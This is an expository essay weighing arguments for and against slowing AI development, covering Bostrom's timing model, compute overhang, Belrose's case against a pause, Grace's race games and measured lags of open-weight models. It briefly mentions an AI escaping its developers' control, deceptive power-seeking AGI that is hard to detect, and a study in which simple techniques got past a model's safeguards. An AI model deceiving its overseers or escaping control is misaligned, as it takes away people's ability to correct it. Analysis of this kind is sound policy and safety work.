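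A more realistic model allows people to wait while safety research reduces the risk. Let *p*₀ be the risk today and *r* the rate at which it falls. Let *m*₀ be the yearly death rate now (1/40) and *m*₁ the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400). The wait that gives living people the longest expected lives is

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)],

or zero if this is negative.

For example, if a 20% risk falls by a tenth each year, waiting a year removes about 2 percentage points of risk. But each person has a 2.5% chance of dying during that year and so losing an 80% chance of a very long life, a loss of about 2 points. The gain and the loss almost cancel, and the best wait is only eight months.

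| Yearly fall in risk | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No wait | No wait | No wait | 14.3 years |
| 10% | No wait | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

The model partly supports the 2022 essays' case for delay. By this model, someone who puts the risk at 50% and expects steady progress should want to wait nine years, even if they care only about people now living. It counts against delay mainly for people who think the risk is low. If research cuts the risk by 10% a year, any risk below about 19% favours launching at once, which includes the 5–10% given by the median researcher in Grace's survey.

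It is also a problem for pessimists who think alignment research is making almost no progress. If the risk falls by only 1% a year, people alive today gain nothing by waiting unless the risk starts above about 69%. The multiplier argument has the same weakness, because an extra researcher-year is worth only as much as the research it produces.

The waiting times depend heavily on values as well as facts. With a 50% risk that falls by 1% a year, the basic model gives no wait. If people value each year 3% less than the one before, the best wait becomes 29 years. If life after superintelligence would also be twice as good, the best wait drops back to zero, and a moderate aversion to gambling with one's life then raises it to 4.4 years. Bostrom did not offer these figures as policy advice. His tentative preference was "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should reach AGI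 quickly and then perhaps pause briefly before deploying it fully.

The living also have conflicting interests. Under the basic formula, if a 20% risk falls by a tenth each year, someone with 60 years left to live should want to wait four years, while someone with ten years left should not want to wait at all. Bostrom thought that giving extra weight to the worst off, including the old and the sick, would favour an earlier launch. Better medicine would favour a later one. He thought it might make sense to wait 50 years if people became confident that other research would soon cut age-related decline by 90%. Some readers complained that he had not estimated how likely this was, although it could overturn the result.

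Most of the criticism of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* concerned who and what Bostrom had left out. On LessWrong, Kulveit objected that ordinary people want more than long and pleasant lives. They also want their children to be happy, for instance, and the world not to end. Habryka argued that if earlier generations had followed the paper's reasoning, they would have gambled everything on tiny chances of immortality. Bostrom replied that he did not endorse the person-affecting view as the whole of ethics and was working out one part of a more complicated position. He added that governments spend far more on their present citizens than on people who might live in the distant future.

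Giving even a little weight to future generations makes the best wait much longer. One commenter rebuilt the basic model and supposed that people would give up 10% of their own life expectancy for the sake of everyone who might come later. If the risk of extinction at launch starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the best wait rises from eight months to 11 years. The life expectancy of people now living would drop from 1,120 years to 1,008, and the risk at launch would fall from about 19% to about 6%. On these assumptions, only someone who gives future people almost no weight would want to hurry.

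The mathematician Olle Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, accused Bostrom of ignoring consent. He doubted that many people would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in return for living to 1,000. Nobody can opt out of the launch of superintelligence the way a patient can refuse risky surgery. Haggstrom thought requiring everyone's agreement would amount to a ban, and asked instead for the consent of "a solid majority of the world's population".

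## Whether delay could make later AI more dangerous

Under the multiplier argument, any year of delay is a year gained. But some people who feared AI thought slowing it early could be worse than not slowing it at all, because progress might later speed up at the most dangerous moment. Grace listed several arguments of this kind, which she found plausible but thought "could basically all go either way". She knew of no decisive analysis of any of them and did not attempt one. Other writers have since examined some of them more closely.

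### How an overhang builds up

An overhang is unused computing power or know-how that accumulates during a pause and allows a sudden jump in AI ability when the pause ends. Suppose a government freezes the size of the largest training run for four years, while the computing power that a dollar buys doubles every two years. When the freeze ends, a company can train with four times the computing power for the same money. If better algorithms also halve the computing power needed for a given level of ability every year, the next run has 4 × 16 = 64 times the effective computing power of the old ones.

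The jump depends on whether chip development and algorithm research also slow. If both proceed at half speed during the freeze, the factor falls from 64 to 8. In *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023), Nora Belrose assumed that the price-performance of AI chips would keep doubling every 2.5 years, as it had from 2006 to 2021. At that rate, better chips alone give a factor of three after four years and 16 after ten.

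In comments on Grace's essay, Rohin Shah gave two main reasons, leaving feasibility aside, to be sceptical of slowing AI. One was that cheaper computing and better algorithms would make it easier for a misaligned AI to take over. He compared this to an old saying that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months.

Shah's second reason was that slowing AI would probably hurt careful developers most. A public campaign might lead to limits on companies that say they are building AGI, and those companies tend to have safety teams. Other companies might then build equally powerful systems and call them tools. Lawmakers could avoid this loophole by basing the limits on computing power instead of on what a company says it is building. Shah also had a more personal reason, which was that he had limited time and thought it better spent on good alignment techniques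 than on trying to prevent AGI.

### Whether companies would catch up

In *Cruxes for overhang* (AI Impacts, 2023), Zach Stein-Perlman concluded that a cap on training leads to a burst of progress only if the cap ends suddenly or companies evade it, and only if companies can then largely catch up to where they would have been without the cap.

He described two simple models of what follows a freeze. In one, companies resume at the old pace from where they stopped. In the other, they jump immediately to where they would have been without the freeze. He thought the truth was somewhere in between. The table shows how much delay a four-year freeze produces under each model, and in a middle case where companies advance at double speed until they have caught up.

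| Time left before dangerous AI when the freeze begins | No catch-up | Catch-up at double speed | Instant catch-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 4 years | 3 years 9 months | 3 years 6 months |
| 6 years | 4 years | 1 year | None |
| 10 years | 4 years | None | None |

Catch-up progress can erase the entire delay from an early freeze, but only a little of the delay from a late one. A late freeze still carries its own danger if it ends abruptly. If catch-up were instant, a company that froze development for four years, starting six months short of dangerous AI, would jump to systems three and a half years beyond that point without having tested anything in between.

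AI doesn't arrive sooner in any of these cases than it would have without the freeze, but people lose time with the intermediate systems. *Against "argument from overhang risk"*, a LessWrong post, says writers often don't make clear whether they think an overhang would make a pause harmful or just less helpful than it seems. In the middle case with six years left, the freeze gains a year but squeezes the last six years of progress into three. It does harm only if the lost time with nearly dangerous systems was worth more than the extra year.

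Stein-Perlman doubted that companies could catch up fully, because developers learn from each training run how to do a larger one and cannot skip several steps without some loss. New models also speed up later progress by bringing in revenue, investment, talented staff and data, and by helping with research, and a freeze would interrupt this. He also doubted that companies barred from larger runs would make up for it with better algorithms, partly because the value of some improvements is only apparent at scale. A commenter on Grace's essay guessed instead that a ban on training runs costing more than $10 million would make AGI arrive slightly sooner by shifting researchers' attention to algorithms.

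A cap could end suddenly if it expired, a court struck it down, or a government repealed it in alarm at a rival's progress. Stein-Perlman therefore preferred a cap that rises gradually, or safety tests for large training runs, to a cap that expires on a fixed date. Evasion is a particular problem for the falling cap that Borlaug proposed. Suppose the cap halves every year for four years while computing power per dollar doubles every two years. Companies could then legally use only a sixteenth of the original computing power, but their original budget would buy four times the original amount, so anyone who evaded the cap on that budget could train with 64 times the legal amount.

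For AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (2023), Jeffrey Heninger searched several hundred graphs of technological progress for cases where an outside event had stopped progress and growth was faster once it resumed. The closest match was the land speed record. The Second World War stopped progress in 1939, while engineers kept developing jet engines for aircraft. Drivers broke few records until 1963, when one was first set in a jet-powered car. Record speeds then rose very quickly for two years but did not quite return to the pre-war trend.

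Heninger suggested several reasons why overhangs are rare. Governments seldom repeal restrictions completely, and even the biologists at Asilomar replaced a temporary moratorium with strict guidelines. A ban drives away investors and students, who may not come back. And if AI companies stop buying chips, chipmakers have less reason to improve them. He also pointed out that supporters of nuclear power hope deregulation would cut construction costs to about their 1960s level, but do not expect costs to fall to where that decade's trend would have taken them by now.

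The several hundred graphs are useful evidence that an overhang is not inevitable, but they are weaker evidence than their number might suggest, because most of the technologies they cover never went through an imposed pause. AI may also be unusual. One reader of AI Impacts replied that most technologies depend mainly on research into the technology itself, whereas AI may depend mainly on computing power, which will get cheaper with or without a pause.

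People disagree about whether computing power would get cheaper as quickly during a pause. In the discussion of *Against "argument from overhang risk"*, a critic objected that Nvidia had grown by selling graphics cards for video games, and that people would want more chips to run existing models even if nobody trained larger ones. The first point is weaker now that most of Nvidia's revenue comes from data centres, but the second is still strong. A broad halt to AI would probably slow chip development considerably, but a ban on larger training runs alone would leave much of the demand for chips in place.

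Those chips could also be used to run AI. A commenter on *Cruxes for overhang* guessed that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on about 10,000 chips but could run it on about eight. If so, the chips used to train it could run about 1,250 copies. An AI that escaped its developers' control after a long pause would have more computing power available to run on, even if companies had never caught up in training. This risk is close to Shah's worry, and a limit on training would not prevent it.

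### Saving delay for the end

If safety research works better with advanced AI at hand, a month's delay is worth more later than now. Larsen and colleagues had made this point in their November post. They thought time was especially valuable if a company gained it by stopping just before deploying a dangerous model, and commenters called such time "end time". A general slowdown, for instance through secrecy about research, has only some of the same benefits.

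In a post on "crunch time" in *Slowing AI*, Stein-Perlman listed what might be different near the end. Researchers would have stronger models to work with and a clearer idea of which kind of system they had to make safe. Governments and companies would take the danger more seriously. Companies could also spend money and effort on making the dangerous model itself safe, which they cannot do before it exists. But he expected that the world might be changing much faster and that many more people would be competing for influence. Many of the advantages also depend on people realising that the end is near.

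Grace described a case where the possible delay is limited, such as when a developer leads its rivals and can slow down only until they catch up. Suppose the lead is 12 months, and a month of safety work at the end achieves three times as much as a month now. A developer that saves its whole lead for the end gets the equivalent of 36 months of present-day work, while one that uses half of it now gets 24.

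This is a good argument against careful companies slowing down alone and early. It is much weaker against measures that do not use up anyone's lead, such as moving funding to safer research across the whole field. One commenter on the November post thought that slowing AI immediately would mostly gain less valuable time, perhaps at the expense of time near the end, but that agreeing on standards now would make it easier to slow down later. Waiting is also risky, because a company that plans to stop three months before dangerous AI will stop too late if dangerous AI arrives four months earlier than it expects.

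Grace also mentioned an argument for speeding up now. If a resource such as funding for hardware can grow only so much each year, developers who push ahead today will have to go more slowly later. AGI would arrive at the same time, but people would spend longer with advanced systems that are not yet catastrophic. Stein-Perlman thought that rapid progress attracts more funding, in which case pushing ahead would bring AGI closer and the argument would fail.

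It is uncertain how much more productive safety work would be if done late in AI development. A commenter on Grace's essay asked why anyone expected progress on alignment before researchers had potentially dangerous AGIs to experiment on. Another replied that having the code for a deceptive, power-seeking AGI would not show anyone how to build an honest one, especially since it is very hard to tell whether a system is deceiving people. If the second commenter is right, stronger models would help more with failures that researchers can detect than with the hidden ones that Yudkowsky feared.

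### Belrose's case against a pause

Belrose, an AI researcher, combined the arguments about overhang and timing in September 2023, during a debate about pausing AI on the EA Forum. She argued that alignment depends on researchers observing how a system behaves, correcting it and trying again. A pause would confine them to models no stronger than GPT-4, which she thought developers could already align quite well. If AI advanced suddenly after the pause, researchers would have little time to correct anything. She believed that almost all the risk of catastrophe from misalignment came from such sudden advances.

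Belrose was optimistic about alignment partly because of how developers train neural networks. Developers can read and change every number in a network, while nobody has that kind of access to a human brain. The usual training method, gradient descent, repeatedly calculates which small changes to those numbers would most improve the system's performance and makes them. Belrose thought this process would tend to remove a secret plan to harm people, because such a plan would not improve performance in training. One reader replied that a system might learn to pursue power because planning and gathering knowledge are useful in training. Researchers could not reliably tell a system that behaves well everywhere from one that behaves well only in the situations it was trained on.

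Before OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, alignment researchers had no general-purpose AI to study, and she thought their mostly theoretical work had achieved very little. Her example of later progress was reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. But researchers had developed that method by 2017, using video games and simulated robots. Advanced models made it far more useful, which supports her view that safety research benefits from them, but the example also shows that earlier research can contribute to later progress.

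Losing access to stronger models would set researchers back less now than in 2022. A pause in 2023 would have left them with GPT-4 to study, while a pause in December 2026 would leave them with far more capable systems.

Belrose doubted governments would end a pause carefully. She argued that even if they lifted it in stages, the computing power companies could legally use would grow faster during those stages than it would have without a pause. She expected disputes over when to lift it, and pressure from countries that had continued AI research. She also thought a pause in only some countries would drive research to less careful ones, an objection that is part of the wider argument about AI races.

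David Manheim, another participant in the debate, called the pause Belrose criticized a "giant straw man". Under the proposals he had in mind, governments would begin by monitoring computing power and regulating the most dangerous models, and would use the time to negotiate permanent international rules. They would not just freeze AI in a few countries for a while and then remove all restrictions. Belrose answered that calling a pause a stopgap does not guarantee that anything will follow it. If the negotiations failed, the world would be left with the partial pause she had described.

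She also opposed an effective global pause. She feared that enforcing it would require a global government powerful enough to become a permanent tyranny, and put the chance of this at roughly 30–40% if the effort succeeded. Here she relied on Matthew Barnett's *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, which distinguishes short moratoriums from those that become lasting bans. Barnett much preferred a brief pause to an indefinite one, which he thought would probably do more harm than good.

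Belrose's two main fears apply to different outcomes. An overhang causes a jump in capabilities only if the pause ends or people evade it, while a permanent tyranny requires a pause that holds. She acknowledged this and argued that both outcomes would be bad, but adding the two dangers together at full strength would overstate the total risk.

Manheim thought the fear of tyranny was exaggerated. Countries have used treaties to limit nuclear weapons and ban chemicals that damage the ozone layer, without creating a world government. *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia*, another reply, similarly argues that restrictions on other technologies have not led to a global police state. These precedents make 30–40% look high. They are less reassuring about a ban that has to last many decades, because cheaper chips and better algorithms would steadily reduce the equipment needed to break it.

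Belrose also argued that supporters of a pause should bear the burden of proof, since governments do not pause most new technologies. A reader of Belrose's essay on LessWrong replied that most new technologies carry almost no risk of catastrophe. Much of the disagreement is over how likely such a catastrophe is. Someone who thinks AI has a 50% chance of killing everyone might accept a considerable risk of tyranny to prevent it, but someone who thinks the chance is 5% should not.

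### The danger from other catastrophes

Delaying AI could also leave people exposed for longer to other dangers, such as nuclear war or engineered pandemics, that a safe and very capable AI might prevent. Nick Beckstead examined this argument in *Differential technological development* (2015), a post on the blog of the charity evaluator GiveWell about which technologies its grantmaking project should help speed up.

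Beckstead used a survey of participants at a 2008 conference in Oxford on global catastrophes. Their median estimate was a 19% chance of human extinction by 2100, of which 5 percentage points came from advanced AI. He spread the other 14 points evenly over the 85 years from 2015 to 2100, or about 0.16 points a year. He assumed that safe AI would reduce these other risks to almost nothing, so each year of delay would add about that much risk.

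He weighed this against the safety research that people could do in the extra time. If 20 years of research would cut the risk from AI from 5% to 2.5%, each year of delay removes 0.125 percentage points of risk, slightly less than it adds. On these numbers, faster AI development is safer overall. But the result is very sensitive to these numbers. If the same research took 15 years, each year would remove about 0.17 points, and the two effects would almost exactly cancel.

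Whether delay makes people safer also depends on how large the risk from AI is compared with other risks. If the risk from AI is 50% and the other risks stay the same, delay makes people safer as long as a year of research removes more than about one three-hundredth of the risk from AI. Most of the people who proposed slowing AI in 2022 thought AI was by far the greatest danger, so Beckstead's argument gives them little reason to hurry unless they think safety research is achieving almost nothing.

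Beckstead had little confidence in the survey and listed many other weaknesses. Risks from new technologies are unlikely to be spread evenly over a century, and AI might not remove all of them. If AGI is due in 2050 and another dangerous technology in 2060, bringing AGI forward to 2045 would not shorten people's exposure to that technology, because AGI would arrive first either way. A commenter added that AI less capable than AGI might help small groups do great damage. In that case, a delay could be dangerous if it stopped AI at a level useful to attackers but not yet able to protect everyone else.

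Grace quoted Beckstead's argument only in a footnote, as a view she had not heard recently, and did not answer it. Her remark that the arguments could go either way referred to those about smoother progress and better-timed research. Beckstead had similarly written that the net effect of faster AI progress on catastrophic risk seemed unclear.

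## The objection that slowing loses a race

The people most willing to slow AI down are the ones who worry about it most. Scott Alexander thought this made slowing dangerous, because if only careful developers hold back, somebody less careful will build AGI instead. Katja Grace doubted that developers were in a race where each of them gains by going faster.

### Alexander's argument

Alexander's August 2022 essay in Astral Codex Ten began with race dynamics, which he called the big fear of people in AI policy. Companies or governments racing to reach AGI first would do the safety work needed to make a system function, but would have little time for longer-term or more theoretical dangers. A single team with a clear lead could study safety at its own pace and deploy nothing until it was confident. People who care about safety should therefore want the leading teams to stay ahead.

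He then imagined a campaign to shame AI companies, like the campaigns against oil companies. He thought it would do the most harm to the companies most responsive to shame, which in 2022 were DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, because they took the arguments about AI risk seriously. If their leaders changed their minds, or enough of their employees resigned, the lead would pass to companies such as Facebook and Salesforce, which cared less about safety. Separately, such a campaign might end the safety community's alliance with the leading companies.

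Alexander asked readers whether they would prefer OpenAI to build superintelligence in 2040 or Facebook to build it in 2044. OpenAI would probably try whatever half-finished alignment methods existed by then, even if they cost time and money. Facebook's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, had said that AI would be fine and that warnings about existential risk were irresponsible. Alexander made up the dates and allowed that the real choice might be between 2030 and 2060. Thirty more years of research might produce alignment methods so good that even sceptics would use them.

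The answer depends on whether the extra research reduces the danger by more than the careless developer increases it. Suppose research cuts the risk by a tenth each year, whoever builds the system. Four years of research cut it by about a third, so Facebook in 2044 is safer unless it is at least 1.5 times as dangerous as OpenAI would be with the same methods. If Facebook is only three months behind, the extra research cuts the risk by less than 3%, and almost any difference in care makes OpenAI safer.

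Alexander's own history of the industry is a reason not to rely too much on careful leaders. He speculated that DeepMind's founders had hoped to gather the best researchers under safety-conscious leadership, so that nobody would need to race. Other people who were worried about AI then founded OpenAI, which probably started a race with DeepMind.

Alexander was open to laws, which can restrain companies that cannot be shamed. He imagined a coalition with trade unions, civil libertarians and critics of biased algorithms, and rules that would let only three large companies research AGI, and only slowly. Those companies might welcome such rules because they would keep out smaller competitors. But American laws do not bind China, whose government considered leadership in AI essential to national security. He therefore added a third option to his question, in which China builds superintelligence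 in 2048.

An agreement with China would solve this problem, but Alexander thought it sounded really hard. When he said this to AI policy specialists, they asked whether it was harder than aligning AI. He conceded the point, writing, "Okay, fine, you win this one." His argument is strong against campaigns that affect only careful companies, but it gives no reason to reject a slowdown that includes their rivals.

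The United States could also slow Chinese AI without China's consent. In October 2022, two months after Alexander's essay, the US government restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. It aimed to protect America's military and technological lead rather than to prevent an AI catastrophe. Still, the restrictions reduced the risk that an American slowdown would put China ahead. They may also have made an agreement with China harder to reach, since they gave the Chinese government a reason to see American talk of safety as another attempt to hold China back.

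### Grace's three games

Grace compared three simple games in which two players each decide whether to build something. The first, an ordinary arms race, is a prisoner's dilemma. Building weapons costs 1 unit, and a player who has more weapons than the other takes 10 units from them. If only one player builds, that player gains 9 and the other loses 10. If both build, each loses 1. Each player does better by building, whatever the other does, so both build, even though neither would have lost anything if both had held back.

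In the second game, the "suicide race", anyone who builds destroys everything. Both players then lose 10, and a builder loses 1 more. Neither player has a reason to build, even if the rival is going to, because building only increases their own loss.

If anyone builds in Grace's third game, the "safety-or-suicide race", there is a 50% chance that it ends like the second game. Otherwise it ends like the first. A player who builds alone has an even chance of gaining 9 or losing 11, an average loss of 1. The table shows each player's average result.

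| Game | Neither builds | Only you build | Only your rival builds | Both build |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arms race | 0 | 9 | −10 | −1 |
| Suicide race | 0 | −11 | −10 | −11 |
| Safety-or-suicide race, 50% chance of doom | 0 | −1 | −10 | −6 |
| The same with a chance of doom *p* | 0 | 9 − 20*p* | −10 | −1 − 10*p* |

In the third game, each player should do whatever the other does. Neither gains by building while the other holds back, or by stopping while the other builds, but both would be better off if both held back than if both built.

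Grace worked out only the 50% case, but her payoffs can be calculated for any chance of doom, *p*, as in the last row. Building alone beats mutual restraint when 9 − 20*p* is greater than 0, which means *p* is below 45%. Building against a rival who builds beats holding back when −1 − 10*p* is greater than −10, which means *p* is below 90%. A player should always build if *p* is below 45% and never build if it is above 90%. In between, each player should do what the other does.

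Copying the other player is hard when neither knows what the other will do. If the chance of doom is 50%, a player does better by building whenever the rival is more than 20% likely to build. At exactly 20%, building and holding back each lose 2 units on average. So two players who would both prefer that neither builds could still race, because neither is at least 80% sure that the other will hold back. Grace thought that holding back silently might be unwise against a rival who was racing by mistake, but that holding back while talking to the rival seemed a good strategy in theory.

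She also warned that all these numbers were invented. For example, human extinction is not ten times as bad as the cost of a research project. The next table shows how the thresholds move when one payoff changes.

| Payoffs | Always build if the chance of doom is | Copy the rival if it is | Never build if it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace's | Below 45% | 45–90% | Above 90% |
| Doom costs each player 100, not 10 | Below 8% | 8–90% | Above 90% |
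| A lone builder takes 2, not 10 | Below 8% | 8–50% | Above 50% |

Assigning a larger loss to extinction doesn't change the upper threshold, because in this game, if one player builds, both face the same chance of doom whether or not the other builds too. But it greatly reduces how much a player must trust the rival for holding back to make sense. If doom means a loss of 100 and has a 50% chance of happening, a player should hold back unless the rival is more than 92% likely to build. If the chance of doom is only 10%, that threshold is 20% again.

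The games also assume that a second project adds no danger. If each project instead had its own 50% chance of killing everyone, a player with Grace's original payoffs should build only if the rival is more than 40% likely to build, up from 20%. But the games may also make holding back look too attractive, because they leave out the possibility that a careful player's AI is safer than a careless one's. That possibility was Alexander's main reason for wanting the careful companies to win.

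People often answer Grace that AI companies are obviously racing and say so themselves. In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, Grace (2026) replied that the companies could be racing even though going fast is against their interests. She compared them to cities hurrying to drag wooden horses through their own gates before their enemies do the same. Nobody knows whether the horses contain treasure or soldiers, and a city does not become safer by bringing in the biggest one. Whether racing is in the companies' interests matters because people use the race to justify endangering others and to argue that rivals will never agree to stop.

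### Safety work that helps a rival

Grace's friends had a better reply, that there might be a small chance of surviving unaligned AI, in which case it would matter enormously who controlled it. They thought it was worth racing for that chance if the other side was going to build AI anyway. Grace asked whether it would be better to work on safety, which would help everyone. They answered that the rivals might not use the research and probably had worse values.

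She doubted that foreign values were much worse, since any humans with access to vast intelligence might have a similar chance of creating a good future. Her friends replied that the rivals might be more foolish and "lock in" their present values, making them permanent before thinking them through. Even if either side would waste most of the future's potential, her friends wanted their own side to be the one doing it.

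Grace found this question complicated and modeled it in a spreadsheet. In the main model, two players divide their effort between safety and capabilities. A player who puts more effort into capabilities is more likely to build AGI first. Each player's AGI benefits from that player's own safety work and from a share of the other's.

Grace gives an example in which racing sounds sensible. She assumes that AI is fairly safe, with an unaligned AGI having a 7% chance of causing doom and a 7% chance of locking in a mediocre future. The rival spends nothing on safety, and would end up with a rather bad future 5% of the time even if its AGI were aligned. A player who also races has a 50% chance of winning. A player who works only on safety is certain to lose, but half of that work also benefits the rival. In Grace's model, working only on safety is still the better choice.

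A rough calculation supports her. Suppose a perfect future is worth 1, extinction is worth 0, and half of full safety gives a 50% chance of alignment. If both players race, whoever wins has an unaligned AGI with an 86% chance of avoiding both doom and a mediocre lock-in. After allowing for the rival's mistakes, the average result is worth about 0.84. If one player works only on safety, the rival always wins but has a 50% chance of an aligned AGI, and the average is about 0.88. Both figures assume that the rival's 5% chance of a mistake also applies when an unaligned AGI turns out well. Otherwise they are 0.86 and 0.91.

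The friends' objections can reverse the result. On the first set of figures, racing becomes better if the rival benefits from less than about 18% of the safety work, or if its values are very different from one's own. Suppose a future that the rival controls is worth a fixed fraction of one's own, and ignore the rival's other mistakes. One should then race if that fraction is below 86%, the chance that an unaligned AGI turns out well. If that chance were only 50%, one should race only if the fraction were below 50%. A rival's worse values are therefore a stronger reason to race when AI is fairly safe than when it is very dangerous.

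Grace thought her models were flawed but better than the intuitions that support racing. In them, the right choice depends on several uncertain numbers, so a rival's worse values alone do not settle whether to race. In a policy paper on what competition between the United States and China might look like in 2028, Anthropic argues that democracies, not authoritarian regimes, must lead in AI. Someone could agree with this and still prefer a slower, safer competition.

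### What winning would bring

Alexander himself became more sceptical about racing. In his 2023 Astral Codex Ten post *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, he argued that the races for electricity, cars and computers made some inventors and their companies rich but didn't change the balance of power, and that every developed country now has all three technologies. Nuclear weapons were different because a country either had them or did not. He thought AI would usually be more like the stealth bomber, where a country two years behind just has a slightly worse version.

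Alexander made an exception for a fast takeoff, in which an AI reaches some threshold and then improves itself so quickly that a six-month lead becomes overwhelming. But nobody would then have time to correct one version of the AI before a much stronger one replaced it, and everyone he knew who believed in fast takeoffs also expected doom. People who wanted to win the race were therefore worrying about a case in which alignment was even more urgent than speed. Alexander would still have wanted careful developers to win if they had known how to align AI, but at the time nobody did.

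Alexander also thought the winner's politics would matter less than people supposed. A successful takeoff would create so much wealth that Xi Jinping, Joe Biden or Mark Zuckerberg could let everyone live well at almost no cost. He thought all three were decent enough to do so, and that choosing between them was not worth any reduction in humanity's chance of survival. This argument is more speculative than the one about electricity. It assumes the winner would remain decent with unlimited power, and such power would allow the kind of permanent mistake that Grace's friends feared.

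One reader of Astral Codex Ten also disputed his historical examples, replying that the United States had dominated car-making from about 1900 to the 1960s and that American trucks had been a great advantage over German horses in the Second World War. Others answered that Germany had lacked oil and industrial capacity, which inventing better cars first would not have provided. The first reader also argued that a large lead gives a country room to slow down and work on safety, as America's lead in nuclear technology had.

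Alexander's argument leaves out cases between ordinary technology and an overnight takeoff. AI progress could be fast enough to make a lead of several months very valuable, but slow enough for developers to correct some mistakes. This is more plausible now than in 2023. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because AI was increasingly able to build the next generation of AI. A small lead could grow under these conditions, so winning is worth more than Alexander assumed, but developers also have less time to find out whether each new system is safe.

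### How far behind the followers are

Alexander's dates put Facebook four years behind OpenAI and China eight years behind. Researchers can now measure follower lag, the time a trailing developer takes to match the leader. They mostly study open-weight models because anyone can download and test them, and because the best ones usually come from Chinese companies.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares each open-weight model with the first publicly available closed model that had scored at least as well on a common index. Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model, was 64 days behind when its developer released it on 4 November 2026. By 3 December it was still the best open-weight model, and its lag had grown to 93 days. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

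Facebook was never far behind by this measure. In July 2024 its parent company, Meta, released Llama 3.1 405B, which Raschka puts 71 days behind the best closed models. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind when it came out in January 2025.

The gap is wider in cybersecurity, where the research group Epoch AI found that open-weight models are 6-7 months behind (Barry 2026, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a similar gap using 70 short tasks and a set of simulated attacks on computer networks (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*). Epoch AI's earlier results for general AI ability are listed on its research page, *Open-weight models*.

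| Date | Source | Ability | Lag of the best open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | General | About 3 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | General | 4 months |
| July 2026 | AISI | Cybersecurity | 4–7 months |
| October 2026 | Barry | Cybersecurity | 6–7 months |
| December 2026 | Raschka | General | About 3 months |

These figures may be too low. A forum post, *How far behind are open models?*, finds that open models lag by only 4–6 months on public tests but by 8–10 months on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see in advance. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they had not released. A New York Times article, *In A.I. Race, U.S. Models Have the Edge* (Volz and Metz, September 2026), reported that Western experts generally put the United States about six months ahead of China. Even ten months is far less than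 the eight years in Alexander's example.

The followers have kept up despite having far less computing power. Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Anthropic attributes China's small lag partly to smuggled chips and to Chinese companies' use of American chips in foreign data centres, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington*. Followers can also train their models on the outputs of a leader's model, a method called distillation.

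To the extent that followers depend on copying, they would slow down if the leaders did. A Chinese company three months behind might need much longer than three months to reach AGI if American companies stopped giving it anything to copy. The measured lag shows how quickly followers can copy, and it may understate how long they would take to do something first.

Alexander's worry about careless followers has some support. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could carry out sophisticated cyberattacks, and gave access only to selected organisations. Within five months the Chinese company Zhipu had released GLM-5.3, a model with similar abilities that anyone can download. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64–100% of simulated attempts but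 failed against Anthropic's own protected models. The researchers work for Anthropic, a competitor of Zhipu, but AISI had also found that safeguards barely hindered its tests of earlier open-weight models.

### What a short lead can pay for

If a leader slows down alone and its follower keeps its own pace, the time it takes the follower to catch up is the lead divided by the fraction by which the leader slows. A company with a three-month lead would be caught in three months if it stopped completely, six months if it worked at half speed, and two and a half years if it worked at 90% of its former speed. A single company may have less time, because its nearest American competitor could be closer behind than the best Chinese one.

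Alexander made a different calculation in a 2025 Astral Codex Ten post, *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*. He accepted for the sake of argument that there was a race, and asked how much of its lead America would lose because of safety laws. He estimated that the United States had ten times as much computing power as China, which he thought gave it a lead of one to two years. The laws under discussion in California and New York would mainly require large companies to publish safety policies, test for dangerous abilities and protect whistleblowers.

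Alexander guessed that the tests would cost a company about $25 million, around a thousandth of the cost of training a leading model. People at AI companies suggested about 1% with staff and delays included. He allowed another 1% for possible later rules, such as outside audits and checks on the location of chips. The American advantage would then fall from 10 times to about 9.8 times. If a tenfold advantage amounts to a lead of one to two years, that lead would shrink by three to six days.

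He argued that chip sales mattered far more. He cited projections that the United States would add 31 times as much computing power as China in 2026 if nobody smuggled chips, but only 10 times as much if smuggling continued at its usual rate. Allowing companies to sell advanced chips directly to China would reduce the ratio to about two. He criticised people who opposed safety laws because of the race but supported such sales. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the US Senate for Anthropic, similarly called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap.

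Alexander even thought that safety laws might help the United States stay ahead. Rules on data-centre security would make it harder for Chinese spies to steal models, and tracking the location of chips would hinder smuggling. American laws might also strengthen the people in China who want more attention to safety. His estimate that ten times the computing power gives a lead of one to two years looks too high compared with the measured lags, but if the lead is shorter, these laws would take even fewer days off it.

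Alexander's calculation is convincing for modest laws, but it defends them by showing that they hardly slow AI. A law that sets the leader back three to six days delays the leader's AGI by only about that long. He accepted that the race objection could become relevant if governments adopted much stricter rules, especially if China had by then solved its chip shortage, which he expected to happen in the 2030s. He also pointed out that most people who want a complete pause are asking for an international one.

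In 2022 he had called China the biggest problem with regulating AI heavily. By 2025 he thought people were greatly exaggerating the danger of losing to China because of the safety laws then under discussion, but he had not abandoned the original objection to a large slowdown by one country alone.

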